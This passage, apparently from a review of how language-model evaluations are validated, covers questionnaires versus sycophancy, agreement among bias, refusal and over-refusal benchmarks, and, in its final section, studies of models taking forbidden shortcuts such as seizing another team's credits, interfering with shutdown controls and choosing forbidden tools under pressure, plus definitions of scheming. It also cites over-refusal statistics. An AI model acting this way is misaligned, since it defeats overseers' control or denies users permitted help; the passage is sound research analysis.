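Some of the same researchers later argued that the Big Five traits had been too broad. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced them with questions based on the theory of planned behavior, which predicts an act from a person's intention to perform that particular act. They asked how a model intended to play a particular card game instead of whether it was cautious.

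The study tested 11 models on four tasks, with about 54 observations per model for each comparison. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, intentions predicted sycophancy at 0.47. The Big Five predicted almost nothing, and the best trait reached only 0.06 or 0.07 on sycophancy, risk-taking and honesty. Of 88 correlations between traits and behavior, three were significant, which is fewer than chance would usually produce, and only one was in the expected direction.

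When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation between intentions and sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models' stated intentions were fairly consistent between the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophancy was not (−0.02). Answering the questionnaire had apparently changed the behavior it was supposed to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues gave models opposite versions of each questionnaire, such as one about avoiding losses in the card game and one about seeking gains, and found that models tend to adopt whatever policy the questions describe.

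Models may still have lasting differences in sycophancy despite the collapse, because Kocielnik and colleagues calculated each correlation within one model, across settings. One model could give in to users twice as often as another in every conversation, and the correlation within each model could still be zero.

Specific questions did predict some behavior. A model's stated attitude toward honesty correlated with how well it judged its own confidence, at 0.67 within one conversation and 0.53 across two. For implicit bias, the correlation was strong but negative, at −0.59 and −0.66, so models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes tended to produce more of them.

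Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had 12 models predict how often they would behave in certain ways in various situations, then compared the predictions with measured rates. Across nine tests, the average correlation was 0.04. In the sycophancy test, which recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, the correlation was 0.03, and many models predicted they would almost never give in.

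Showing the models the exact test questions raised the average to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well (0.28). The models' answers therefore seem to reflect general knowledge about AI systems more than knowledge of themselves. The measured behavior of other models better predicted (0.67) which school and university subjects would lead a given model to abandon correct answers. Much of the variation in sycophancy within a model therefore comes from the situation and is shared across models.

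### Do broad traits predict single acts in people?

Kocielnik and colleagues point out that in people, too, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behavior rarely exceeds about 0.20, while the correlation for intentions reaches about 0.47. Traits therefore account for at most about 4 percent of the variation in behavior, and intentions for up to about 22 percent. A near-zero correlation in language models thus differs less from the human result than it first appears. One of the pooled Big Five correlations had a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.15. If the interval around the highest trait correlation, 0.07, were equally wide, it would extend to just below 0.20.

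Broad traits predict the average of many different acts better than they predict a single act. If a trait correlated at 0.20 with each of 20 acts, and the acts correlated with one another at 0.10, the trait would correlate at about 0.53 with their average, because the peculiarities of single acts partly cancel out. A fairer test of "agreeableness" would therefore compare the questionnaire with behavior averaged across many situations. It would also compare models with one another, since a trait is supposed to distinguish individuals.

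### Comparisons across many models

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, measured behavior on a much larger scale. They filtered and sampled 345,667 records of models working as agents (carrying out tasks in several steps, for example with software tools), which left 27,803 records from 80 models. They kept 79 measures of action and language that were stable within tasks, consistent across tasks and different between models. They then used factor analysis to group these into six traits, which they named planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist.

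The models clearly differed in behavior, but their scores on the Big Five questionnaires did not reflect those differences. The mean absolute correlation between the six traits and the Big Five was 0.11, and no correlation was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Unrelated scores from 80 models would give a mean of about 0.09 by chance.

This is strong evidence against using the questionnaires to predict how agents work, but it is less informative about agreeableness. None of the six traits obviously corresponds to agreeableness, and a model repairing software has few chances to be considerate. Zhao and colleagues expected "energetic" to match extraversion and found a correlation of only 0.07, but either trait could be misnamed.

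Human traits may be the wrong ones to measure in language models. To test this, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about behavior typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Contreras gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers formed five highly reliable factors (0.93 or above): responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

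Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample. Human and model raters agreed moderately well about how the 25 models behaved (0.51), but those models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. Verbosity was the only factor with a sizable correlation (0.40), and even that was not clearly different from zero. In baboons, by comparison, observers' ratings correlated with the food test at 0.56.

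The correlation for deference, the factor that sounds closest to agreeableness, was −0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.23, so a modest positive link is still possible. The human ratings of deference also had low reliability (0.31), which would have limited any correlation to about 0.55. Contreras notes that models from one developer share training data and methods, so 25 models provide less information than 25 unrelated individuals would.

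Contreras wrote some questionnaire items as direct statements and others as short scenarios with four possible responses. The two formats were meant to measure the same qualities, but the models' rankings on the two were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Treating the two sets of scores as interchangeable would be a jingle fallacy, even though both come from the same questionnaire.

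In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared self-reports with behavior on the same subjects, which ruled out a mismatch in subject as another explanation for the gap. They rewrote statements about empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and emotion regulation as general advice, then built realistic scenarios from each statement. Self-reports from 25 models still predicted their recommendations poorly. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting, then advised users to act on impulse.

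Put side by side, the main results depend heavily on what the researchers compared:

| Compared across | Self-report | Behavior | Correlation | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| characters set by instructions, within a model | Big Five | social media posts | 0.67 | Serapio-García and colleagues |
| settings within a model, one conversation | intentions | sycophancy | 0.47 | Kocielnik and colleagues |
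| settings within a model, two conversations | intentions | sycophancy | −0.07 | Kocielnik and colleagues |
| situations within a model | predicted rates | nine tests | 0.04 | Blandfort and Pawar |
| traits within a model | Big Five | probable replies | 0.26 and 0.11 | Song and colleagues |
| 80 models | Big Five | six agent traits | 0.11 (ignoring signs) | Zhao and colleagues |
| 25 models | five traits of language models | human ratings | 0.09 | Contreras |

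In the first two rows, the same text influenced both scores. That text was the instruction to play a character in the posts experiment and the questionnaire in the single conversation. Both correlations could therefore be largely due to method variance.

### Are agreeableness, warmth, compliance and sycophancy one tendency?

Suppose a user asks for comments on a weak poem. A warm reply is kind in tone, a compliant reply provides the requested comments, and a sycophantic reply praises the poem because the user seems proud of it. A reply that kindly explains why the poem doesn't work would be warm and compliant but not sycophantic. The three words have different meanings, but treating them as names for separate traits could still be a jangle fallacy if models that are high on one are always high on the others.

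Warmth and sycophancy seem to be linked. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* article by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, whose title states the main result: *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. But warmth can increase sycophancy without the two being the same trait. If they were one tendency, training a model to stop giving in to users should also make it colder.

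In the persona experiment, by contrast, an agreeable persona had little effect on sycophancy. Perhaps warmth and agreeableness are different things in a language model, or perhaps training changes behavior that prompting doesn't. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training one copy of a model to be warm and another to be agreeable, prompting two more copies in the same two ways, and giving all four the same sycophancy test.

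Compliance looks separate from the other traits in Contreras's questionnaire. Guardedness, which covers refusing doubtful requests, was almost unrelated to the other four factors, with correlations of at most 0.09. A model that described itself as responsive was no less likely to describe itself as quick to refuse. But these self-reports hardly matched behavior, so they show only how models answer questions about compliance.

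An experiment on one small model gives some evidence for a broader trait. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for features, or patterns of internal activity, that distinguish agreeable from disagreeable reactions to the same situation. The feature they chose was active in 202 of 500 agreeable examples and 45 of 500 disagreeable ones. Strengthening or weakening such features shifted the model's choices across a separate set of situations and changed its performance on social tasks.

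One internal feature can therefore influence several kinds of agreeable behavior, which a questionnaire score alone could not show. But the feature was inactive in about 60 percent of the agreeable examples, so it captures only part of what "agreeableness" covers. The experiment also doesn't show that models differ from one another in this feature, or that strengthening it makes a model more sycophantic.

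"Sycophancy" may itself cover more than one tendency. Han and colleagues counted changed answers on moral dilemmas, where it might be reasonable to consider a user's opinion. Blandfort and Pawar counted correct answers that a model abandoned, which is harder to defend. A model could be open to persuasion about ethics but still keep its correct answers about chemistry.

Researchers would need a multitrait-multimethod matrix, with models as the individuals, to settle whether the four words name one tendency. They could measure each quality with human ratings of ordinary replies and with a behavioral test, which would give eight scores per model. About 29 models would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between two tests of sycophancy. Showing that those tests correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of warmth would take many more models, and closely related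 models would add less information than the same number of independent ones.

Until someone does this, "agreeableness" is a reasonable name for a questionnaire score or for a style of writing that a prompt produces. A developer who wants to know whether a model gives in to its users has to test that directly.

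## Do benchmarks with the same label agree about language models?

Developers usually compare language models by benchmark scores, not by personality questionnaires. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and it usually has a label such as "reasoning" or "bias". Several benchmarks often share a label, so researchers can test the same models on all of them and see whether the rankings agree, as they would when comparing boldness tests on the same animals. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*.

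### How the researchers assigned labels and compared scores

The models came from 31 families, and those of known size ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Seventeen benchmarks tested capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization). The other 39 tested safety (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behavior).

Desai and colleagues assigned the labels by taking a short phrase from the paper that introduced each benchmark and grouping similar phrases. Where HELM, an earlier large benchmark study, already had a category for a benchmark, they used that. The groups are broad. For example, "safety detection" includes one benchmark whose creators wrote of "safety discrimination capabilities" and another whose creators wrote of a "content safety" dataset. Some of the shared names therefore come from Desai and colleagues, not the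 benchmarks' creators. Disagreement within such a group shows that the benchmarks aren't interchangeable, but their creators may not have thought they were.

The researchers dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one. They dropped four more because scores depended too much on whether models followed the answer format. In one of these, the instructions asked for a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

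For the remaining 48, they ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings. They then averaged these correlations separately for pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels.

A second analysis used individual answers from the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring. It assumed that the chance of a right answer depends on a model's ability, $\theta$, and the question's difficulty, $b$:

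$P(\text{right}) = 1 / (1 + e^{-(\theta - b)})$

Desai and colleagues fitted each pair of benchmarks in two ways, with one shared ability per model and with a separate ability for each benchmark, and tested the predictions on answers they had held back. If a language model has an ability of 1 on one benchmark and −1 on the other, it would get 73 percent of questions of difficulty 0 right on the first and 27 percent on the second. A single ability of 0 would wrongly predict 50 percent on both.

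They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows how much AUC improved using separate abilities instead of one. A value near zero means one ability was enough.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| capability, same label | 0.012 |
| safety, same label | 0.032 |
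| knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
| reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
| reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| over-refusal with over-refusal | 0.010 |
| refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

### Safety benchmarks that share a label

Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower. Among benchmarks for refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs with the same label had correlations near or below zero. Someone looking for the least biased model could easily have chosen a different one by using a different bias benchmark. The difference between capability and safety was larger among models released from October 2024 onward (0.38) than among earlier ones (0.21), so old, weak models don't explain the difference.

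Noise is a less likely explanation here than in most animal studies. Many of these scores are averages over about 1,000 answers, so a percentage score has a standard error of at most 1.6 points. The researchers also compared their rankings with HELM's and found an average correlation of 0.74 on the ten shared benchmarks they kept, but this is a crude check because it covered only three models.

The benchmarks labeled "bias" reward quite different behavior. Some penalize a model for treating people differently because of their gender or race, while another rewards it for treating groups differently when the situation calls for it. A model that always treated everyone alike would do well on the first kind and badly on the second. The instructions that Desai and colleagues list for the second kind told models to ignore protected characteristics, which may have lowered the scores of models that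 did so.

In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreements by using a search tool that collects questions on a given subject from more than 20 benchmark suites. They ranked eight models on an established test and again on the questions the tool found. The two rankings agreed well for some subjects but were partly reversed for others. The best models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could drop almost to the bottom when the task was to complete a passage. For "solving puzzles", models had to count colored objects in one benchmark and help a beginner with a crossword in another. Eight models are too few for precise correlations, but the examples show that one name can cover different tasks.

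A safety concept may have several dimensions, so Desai and colleagues don't treat weak correlations between its benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are bad. They compare such a concept to the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health. The signs need not correlate for the total to be useful. "Bias" could be a similar composite, with parts such as stereotyped answers and unfair decisions. Each benchmark would then measure only one part, and a developer who reported a single benchmark would leave out the rest.

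### A mix-up over the word "jangle"

It is a jingle fallacy to treat benchmarks as interchangeable when they share the name "bias" but measure different things. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this the jangle fallacy in *The Proxy Presumption*. They studied measures based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Researchers often calculate how similar two embeddings are and report the result as "novelty", "creativity" or "bias".

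Li and colleagues reviewed 17 papers that proposed measures of social concepts. None of the papers fully showed that its measure was distinct from nuisances such as topic or writing style. Li and colleagues therefore warn that the measures in two papers on "bias" may be measuring different mixtures of things. They call this the "jangle fallacy" and cite Kelley's book for the term, but Kelley used it for the opposite error.

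Their warning is sound, and they do describe a jangle fallacy elsewhere in their argument, where they report that researchers have used nearly identical similarity scores to measure distinct concepts. But readers searching for work on jangle fallacies will find both problems under that name.

### Do "reasoning" and "knowledge" name different abilities?

Among the capability benchmarks, the labels made almost no difference to how well the rankings agreed. Excluding summarization, which did differ from the others, the average correlation was the same to two decimal places for pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels. In the item-level analysis, a reasoning benchmark had slightly more in common with a knowledge benchmark than with another reasoning benchmark. The gain from separate abilities was 0.011 for the first pairing and 0.016 for the second, and a smaller gain means the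 benchmarks have more in common.

If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are two names for one ability, reporting them as separate strengths is a jangle fallacy. But the two could also correlate only because both depend on a general ability that affects nearly every test.

There is good evidence for such a factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4 percent for recent frontier models.

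Some of the correlation between benchmarks reflects model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found an average correlation of 0.64 among 19 tasks, which fell to 0.48 after adjusting for the number of parameters. A sample that includes both tiny and very large models will produce high correlations between almost any two capability tests, just as a sample of readers with similar ability can produce low correlations between reading tests. The size of the general factor also depends on the analysis. In Kearns's data, the largest factor explained 72 percent of the shared variation in the raw scores but 41 percent after a transformation that allowed for scores leveling off near the top and bottom of the scale.

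Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability and suggest that future work should, but doing so might not separate the labels. General ability raises correlations both within and between labels. If reasoning benchmarks also shared a specific reasoning ability, they should still agree with one another more than with knowledge benchmarks, and on average they don't.

Differences in format could be hiding such an ability. All four knowledge benchmarks in the item-level analysis were multiple-choice, while the reasoning benchmarks ranged from multiple-choice law questions to math problems with written answers. That may have made the knowledge benchmarks look more alike than the reasoning ones.

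*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives another reason not to merge the labels too quickly. In a leading theory of human intelligence, reasoning is one of several broad abilities that correlate because of a general factor. Psychologists expect good reasoners to have good memories too, but they still distinguish reasoning from memory. Freiesleben recommends stating how an ability should relate to others before building a benchmark for it. A high correlation could then support a label if it matched the stated relationship.

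Two other studies suggest that benchmarks measure more than general ability. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. General ability alone predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.90, and adding a specific ability for each benchmark raised this to 0.95. Because each specific ability was tied to one benchmark, it could reflect that benchmark's format as easily as anything its label describes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis that found a second component spanning several of the usual labels. This component, called "Claudiness", describes models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and math, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

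"Reasoning" and "knowledge" scores are therefore largely interchangeable for ranking a wide range of models, but it is still unclear whether they measure the same ability. A stronger test would try to change one score without the other, for example by giving models reference books during the exam. If knowledge scores rose much more than reasoning scores, that would be a good reason to keep both names.

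### Safety scores that follow general ability

General ability also affects scores on some safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each chat model a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks and compared it with the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Capability correlated at 0.79 with MT-Bench and 0.62 with Chatbot Arena. Both test how well answers match human preferences, and Ren and colleagues classed them as alignment benchmarks. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so these two were about as closely related to capability as capability benchmarks are to each other. A company could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

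Desai and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts. The average difference was 0.04, ignoring the signs of the correlations.

WMDP, a benchmark of unsafe behavior, asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a knowledgeable model tends to look more dangerous. But refusals count as wrong answers, so a low score can reflect either ignorance or caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, which would make it look ignorant even if it knew the answers.

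### Does the format matter more than the concept?

In a multitrait-multimethod matrix, tests of the same trait should agree more than tests that share only a method. Several bias benchmarks failed this check when Desai and colleagues compared their scores for gender bias and racial bias. The average correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the average correlation between scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

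Two benchmarks of gender bias agree much less with each other than gender and racial bias do on a single benchmark. This is a problem because a model's gender bias score on one benchmark is a poor guide to its score on another. The high correlation between gender and racial bias on one benchmark isn't a problem by itself, since training could reduce both at once.

The researchers then tested the effect of score format on benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The three formats were multiple-choice questions, free answers that had to match a reference, and free answers scored by another language model. Benchmarks that shared a format or a concept tended to agree more closely, but format was about twice as strong a predictor (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language model and all others, the coefficient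 for format rose to 0.526 and that for concept fell to −0.058.

The first comparison is more convincing than the second. All but one of the refusal benchmarks used a language model as the scorer, while none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did, so format and concept overlapped heavily. The exception was a multiple-choice test from SG-Bench, a safety benchmark suite. In the second comparison, every pair with the same concept but different formats included that test. Its rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of other refusal benchmarks, but one test isn't enough to show how much concepts matter in general.

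The choice of scorer doesn't seem to explain the result. When Desai and colleagues rescored four benchmarks with a different language model, the effect of format was essentially unchanged. Format may matter because choosing the safe option from a list and declining a harmful request are different behaviors. The format would then be part of what the test measures, just as being at home may be part of what a test on a mink measures.

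A cleaner test would keep the content the same and change only the format. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) offers a way to do this with BBQ, a multiple-choice bias benchmark. A model continues a short story about two people from different social groups, and BBQ's questions are then asked about the finished story. If the same models ranked differently on the two versions, subject matter could not be the reason, because both versions cover the same subject.

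### A bias benchmark that partly measures reasoning

BBQ's label as a bias benchmark is doubtful. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", which is correct because the passage doesn't show who is strong. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype or just reasoning badly.

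Suppose two models each answer 100 questions of this kind:

| | Correct ("not answerable") | Stereotyped answer | Opposite answer | Accuracy | Stereotyped minus opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 20 points |
| Model B | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 0 points |

Model A reasons better than model B, but all its mistakes follow the stereotype. Model B guesses more often, but its guesses don't favor either answer. Anyone who used accuracy to measure bias would conclude that model B was more biased.

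BBQ's creators avoided this problem by proposing separate scores for accuracy and bias, as *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) explains. They also wrote versions of the questions in which the passage does give the answer. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) points out that without them, a model that always chose "unknown" would look unbiased when it might not be.

Developers often report only the benchmark's accuracy score. According to Desai and colleagues, it was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

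Desai and colleagues tested BBQ accuracy because an earlier factor analysis had grouped it with reasoning. Ignoring signs, its average correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95 percent interval, 0.07 to 0.23). The difference held for older and newer models.

The evidence against calling BBQ accuracy "bias" is stronger than the evidence for calling it "reasoning", as with the names for the baboons' reactions to a snake. Bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another, so even a modest correlation with reasoning benchmarks could be higher than the correlation with other bias benchmarks. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks also rank models similarly, so "general ability" might describe BBQ accuracy as well as "reasoning" does. The safest choice is to call it "accuracy on BBQ" and report it alongside the bias score.

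DecodingTrust's fairness test, a second bias benchmark, had a similar problem. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as race, gender, age and education, and the test compares the predictions across groups. A model with more information about real inequality may predict larger gaps and so score as less fair. The test's scores correlated negatively with scores on knowledge benchmarks, and this correlation was stronger than the one with other bias benchmarks.

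### Refusal and over-refusal

The labels "refusal" and "over-refusal" worked much better. Refusal benchmarks measure how often a model declines harmful requests. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether it also declines harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill weeds. Models that declined more harmful requests tended to answer fewer harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42 between the two sets of scores.

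This is good evidence that a refusal score can't substitute for an over-refusal score. Several benchmarks contain both kinds of request and use the same scorer for both, so a difference in format can't explain why the rankings diverge. Desai and colleagues also tried to replace the over-refusal label, but their results supported it. The correlations between OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, and other over-refusal benchmarks were 0.52 to 0.62 higher than its correlations with reasoning, knowledge or comprehension benchmarks.

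It is weaker evidence for two separate traits, because a single tendency toward caution would also raise one score and lower the other. The item-level gain of 0.062 from separate abilities doesn't rule this out, because a single ability in that analysis can't raise one score while lowering the other. For this reason, Desai and colleagues reversed the scores on privacy and unsafe-behavior benchmarks before pairing them with capability benchmarks. Repeating the refusal comparison with over-refusal scores reversed would show whether two abilities still predict the answers better than one.

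Even if caution explains much of the pattern, developers need both scores. Suppose two models each decline 95 percent of harmful requests, but one also declines 40 percent of harmless ones and the other only 5 percent. Their refusal scores are identical, although the second is much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The correlation between refusal and over-refusal scores was weaker among newer models (−0.30) than among older ones (−0.51), which would make sense if developers were getting better at teaching this distinction. But with only 26 newer and 27 older models, the difference could be due to chance.

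## Does "power-seeking" name one tendency in language models?

Researchers use "power-seeking" for a behavior people fear in future AI systems, a mathematical property of ideal agents, a wish that models express in writing, and actions that models take in simulated workplaces. A low score on one of these is a reason to worry less about the others only if the measures are correlated.

### What the label covers

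In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that capable systems that plan ahead would have a reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective. He worries about systems whose flawed objectives lead them to do this in ways nobody intended. Power-seeking in this sense is defined by its cause as well as by the behavior, so a test that records only what a model does can't show that the model is power-seeking.

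Turner and colleagues proved a formal version of part of this reasoning in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent can go left to one final outcome, or right to a room that leads to any of three others. If the rewards for the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, the best plan three times out of four is to go right, which keeps more options open. The result concerns optimal plans in environments with certain symmetries, and nobody has shown that language models follow optimal plans. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) goes further than the proof when it cites the result for the idea that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems will naturally seek power.

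Other researchers score what models write. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that Perez and colleagues (2022) found larger models, and models with more training on human feedback, more prone to express a desire to seek power and avoid shutdown. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses questions labeled "power-seeking-inclination", which ask about interest in influence, authority and control. *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) rates written answers from 1 to 4 by how much they express a desire for power or value influence. All of these are self-reports, which predicted behavior poorly in the studies of agreeableness.

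Azarm and colleagues score actions instead. They put models in charge of a simulated computer system and check whether the models gather more resources than the task requires, avoid oversight or resist termination without needing to.

In *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), "power-seeking" is one of six kinds of pressure applied to a model. The test gives the model a permitted tool and a forbidden tool for the same job, and the permitted one always returns an error. It then applies one of the pressures, which also include a deadline, a shortage of resources and "self-preservation", and records how often the model picks the forbidden tool. A high score under "power-seeking" means that the model often picked the forbidden tool when it had an incentive such as gaining more autonomy, not that it sought power on its own.

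| Source | Use of "power-seeking" | What the researchers score |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | unintended efforts to gain and keep power, caused by faulty objectives | nothing (an argument about future systems) |
| Turner and colleagues | optimal plans that keep options open | nothing (a mathematical proof) |
| Zhang and colleagues (*Cortex*) | desire for power or influence | written answers |
| Azarm and colleagues | taking more resources or control than a task needs | actions and stated reasoning |
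| Sehwag and colleagues | a pressure on the model | choice of a forbidden tool |

Scores in *PropensityBench* can be very high, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79.0 percent. But o4-mini's score rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent when the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names and left the warnings about their consequences unchanged. Much of that model's result therefore reflects its reaction to alarming tool names.

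### Seven tasks with a tempting shortcut

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether models take shortcuts in ordinary-looking computer work. Each of their seven tasks had an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one, a team was running out of cloud credits, and the shortcut was to take another team's credits without approval. Other shortcuts involved overriding a maintenance stop or interfering with the controls that were about to shut down a machine.

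The researchers ran eight versions of each task three times on each of ten models, for 168 runs per model and 1,680 in all. They scored each run mainly from the final state of the system, so a model's description of its own conduct didn't affect the result. Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent.

The table shows the number of these cases in each version. Most of the counts are published percentage differences converted back into numbers of runs.

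| Version | Cases in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
| Model under observation | 6 |
| Vague rule about the shortcut | 14 |
| Success described as critical | 4 |
| Critical, with the model's existence at stake | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Approved route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the approved route increased the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while raising the stakes made no difference. In 18 of the 86 cases, the rules permitted the shortcut. These cases don't fit Carlsmith's definition, because a model that uses a permitted option is not gaining power in an unintended way.

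The cases were also concentrated in a few tasks and models. Three tasks accounted for 73 of them (84.9 percent), and two Gemini models for 57 (66.3 percent). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

### One general tendency or several local ones?

The results for the Gemini models suggest a general tendency. Taken together, the two models took the shortcut more often than the other eight in all seven tasks, and the gap stayed between 10.1 and 17.0 points whichever task the researchers left out. But both models come from one developer, so this is closer to a single comparison than to a pattern across ten independent models.

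The concentration in three tasks is only weak evidence for task-specific tendencies, because some tasks may elicit more power-seeking than others, just as more fish will leave a shelter if the water outside is calm. If one tendency governed all seven tasks, the models would rank in roughly the same order on each, even if the average rate varied. With separate tendencies, the order would change from task to task, with one model prone to taking resources and another to resisting shutdown.

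There were too few cases to check the order. The four tasks with the fewest cases produced only 13 in 960 runs. Each model attempted each task 24 times. A model with a true rate of 2 percent would have no cases in 24 runs about 62 percent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 4 percent would have none about 38 percent of the time. Zero cases on one task is compatible with a true rate as high as about 14 percent, and even zero in all 168 runs is compatible with about 2 percent.

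The themes of the tasks don't predict the rates well, though. Two tasks involved interfering with shutdown controls, but only one of them was among the three with the most cases. The tasks about resources were split in the same way, since taking another team's credits was common but using a privileged account to get computing time was not. A developer who tested one kind of resource-taking could badly misjudge the rate of another.

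If there is a general tendency, it may be to finish the job rather than to gain power. The version with a permitted but useless shortcut is a control trial, like the empty compartment in the stickleback experiment. Cases fell from 17 to 1, so models rarely took the shortcut when it didn't help with the task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also had language models audit all 86 cases, which supported a task-directed shortcut in 83. In 74 of those, the model had tried the approved route first.

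In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most cases, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved route was blocked. A reminder to report obstacles cut this to 4 of 18, as did a clearer statement of the rule and an approved way to record that the task was stuck. Eighteen runs per condition is a small sample, but the size of the drop also suggests that many of the shortcuts happened because the model had no accepted way to stop.

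In Carlsmith's argument, power is also a means to an end, so an interest in finishing the task doesn't rule out power-seeking. But if the argument is right, power should be useful for many different goals, and a model that seeks it should sometimes take more than the current task needs. In one run, the team was 500 credits short and the model GLM-5.1 transferred exactly 500. It broke the rule on approval but didn't stockpile anything.

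Azarm and colleagues found a similar link with obstacles. Another language model, acting as judge, flagged power-seeking in 1.0 percent of tasks that took five turns or fewer and 8.7 percent of those that took 16 to 20 turns. A threat to terminate the model for poor results didn't raise the average rate, which was 1.0 percent with the threat alone and 2.0 percent without it.

### Do the other names describe different behavior?

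Researchers have several other names for this kind of rule-breaking. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses "cheating" to describe a model's persistent attempts to get around a security test that a setup error had made impossible to solve. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues might have counted these attempts as instrumentally convergent behavior, their name for all seven shortcuts, and other researchers might have called them reward hacking or specification gaming. Anthropic uses "reckless or destructive actions" for things its Claude Mythos 5 model sometimes does in pursuit of a user's goals.

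Some of these names are near-synonyms. Hadshar defines specification gaming as meeting the literal terms of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and lists reward hacking, reward gaming and proxy gaming as related terms. Treating each as a separate problem would be a jangle fallacy unless someone showed that they come apart. Other names make distinct claims, and researchers can check those:

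| Name | Feature that would justify it | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | the model meets the stated target but not its purpose | compare the score with the work done |
| Power-seeking | the model takes or keeps more control than the task needs | see what it keeps after the task ends |
| Instrumental convergence | the same step serves many different goals | change the goal and leave the opportunity in place |
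| Scheming | the model secretly pursues a goal its users didn't give it | see whether it hides more when disclosure would get it stopped |

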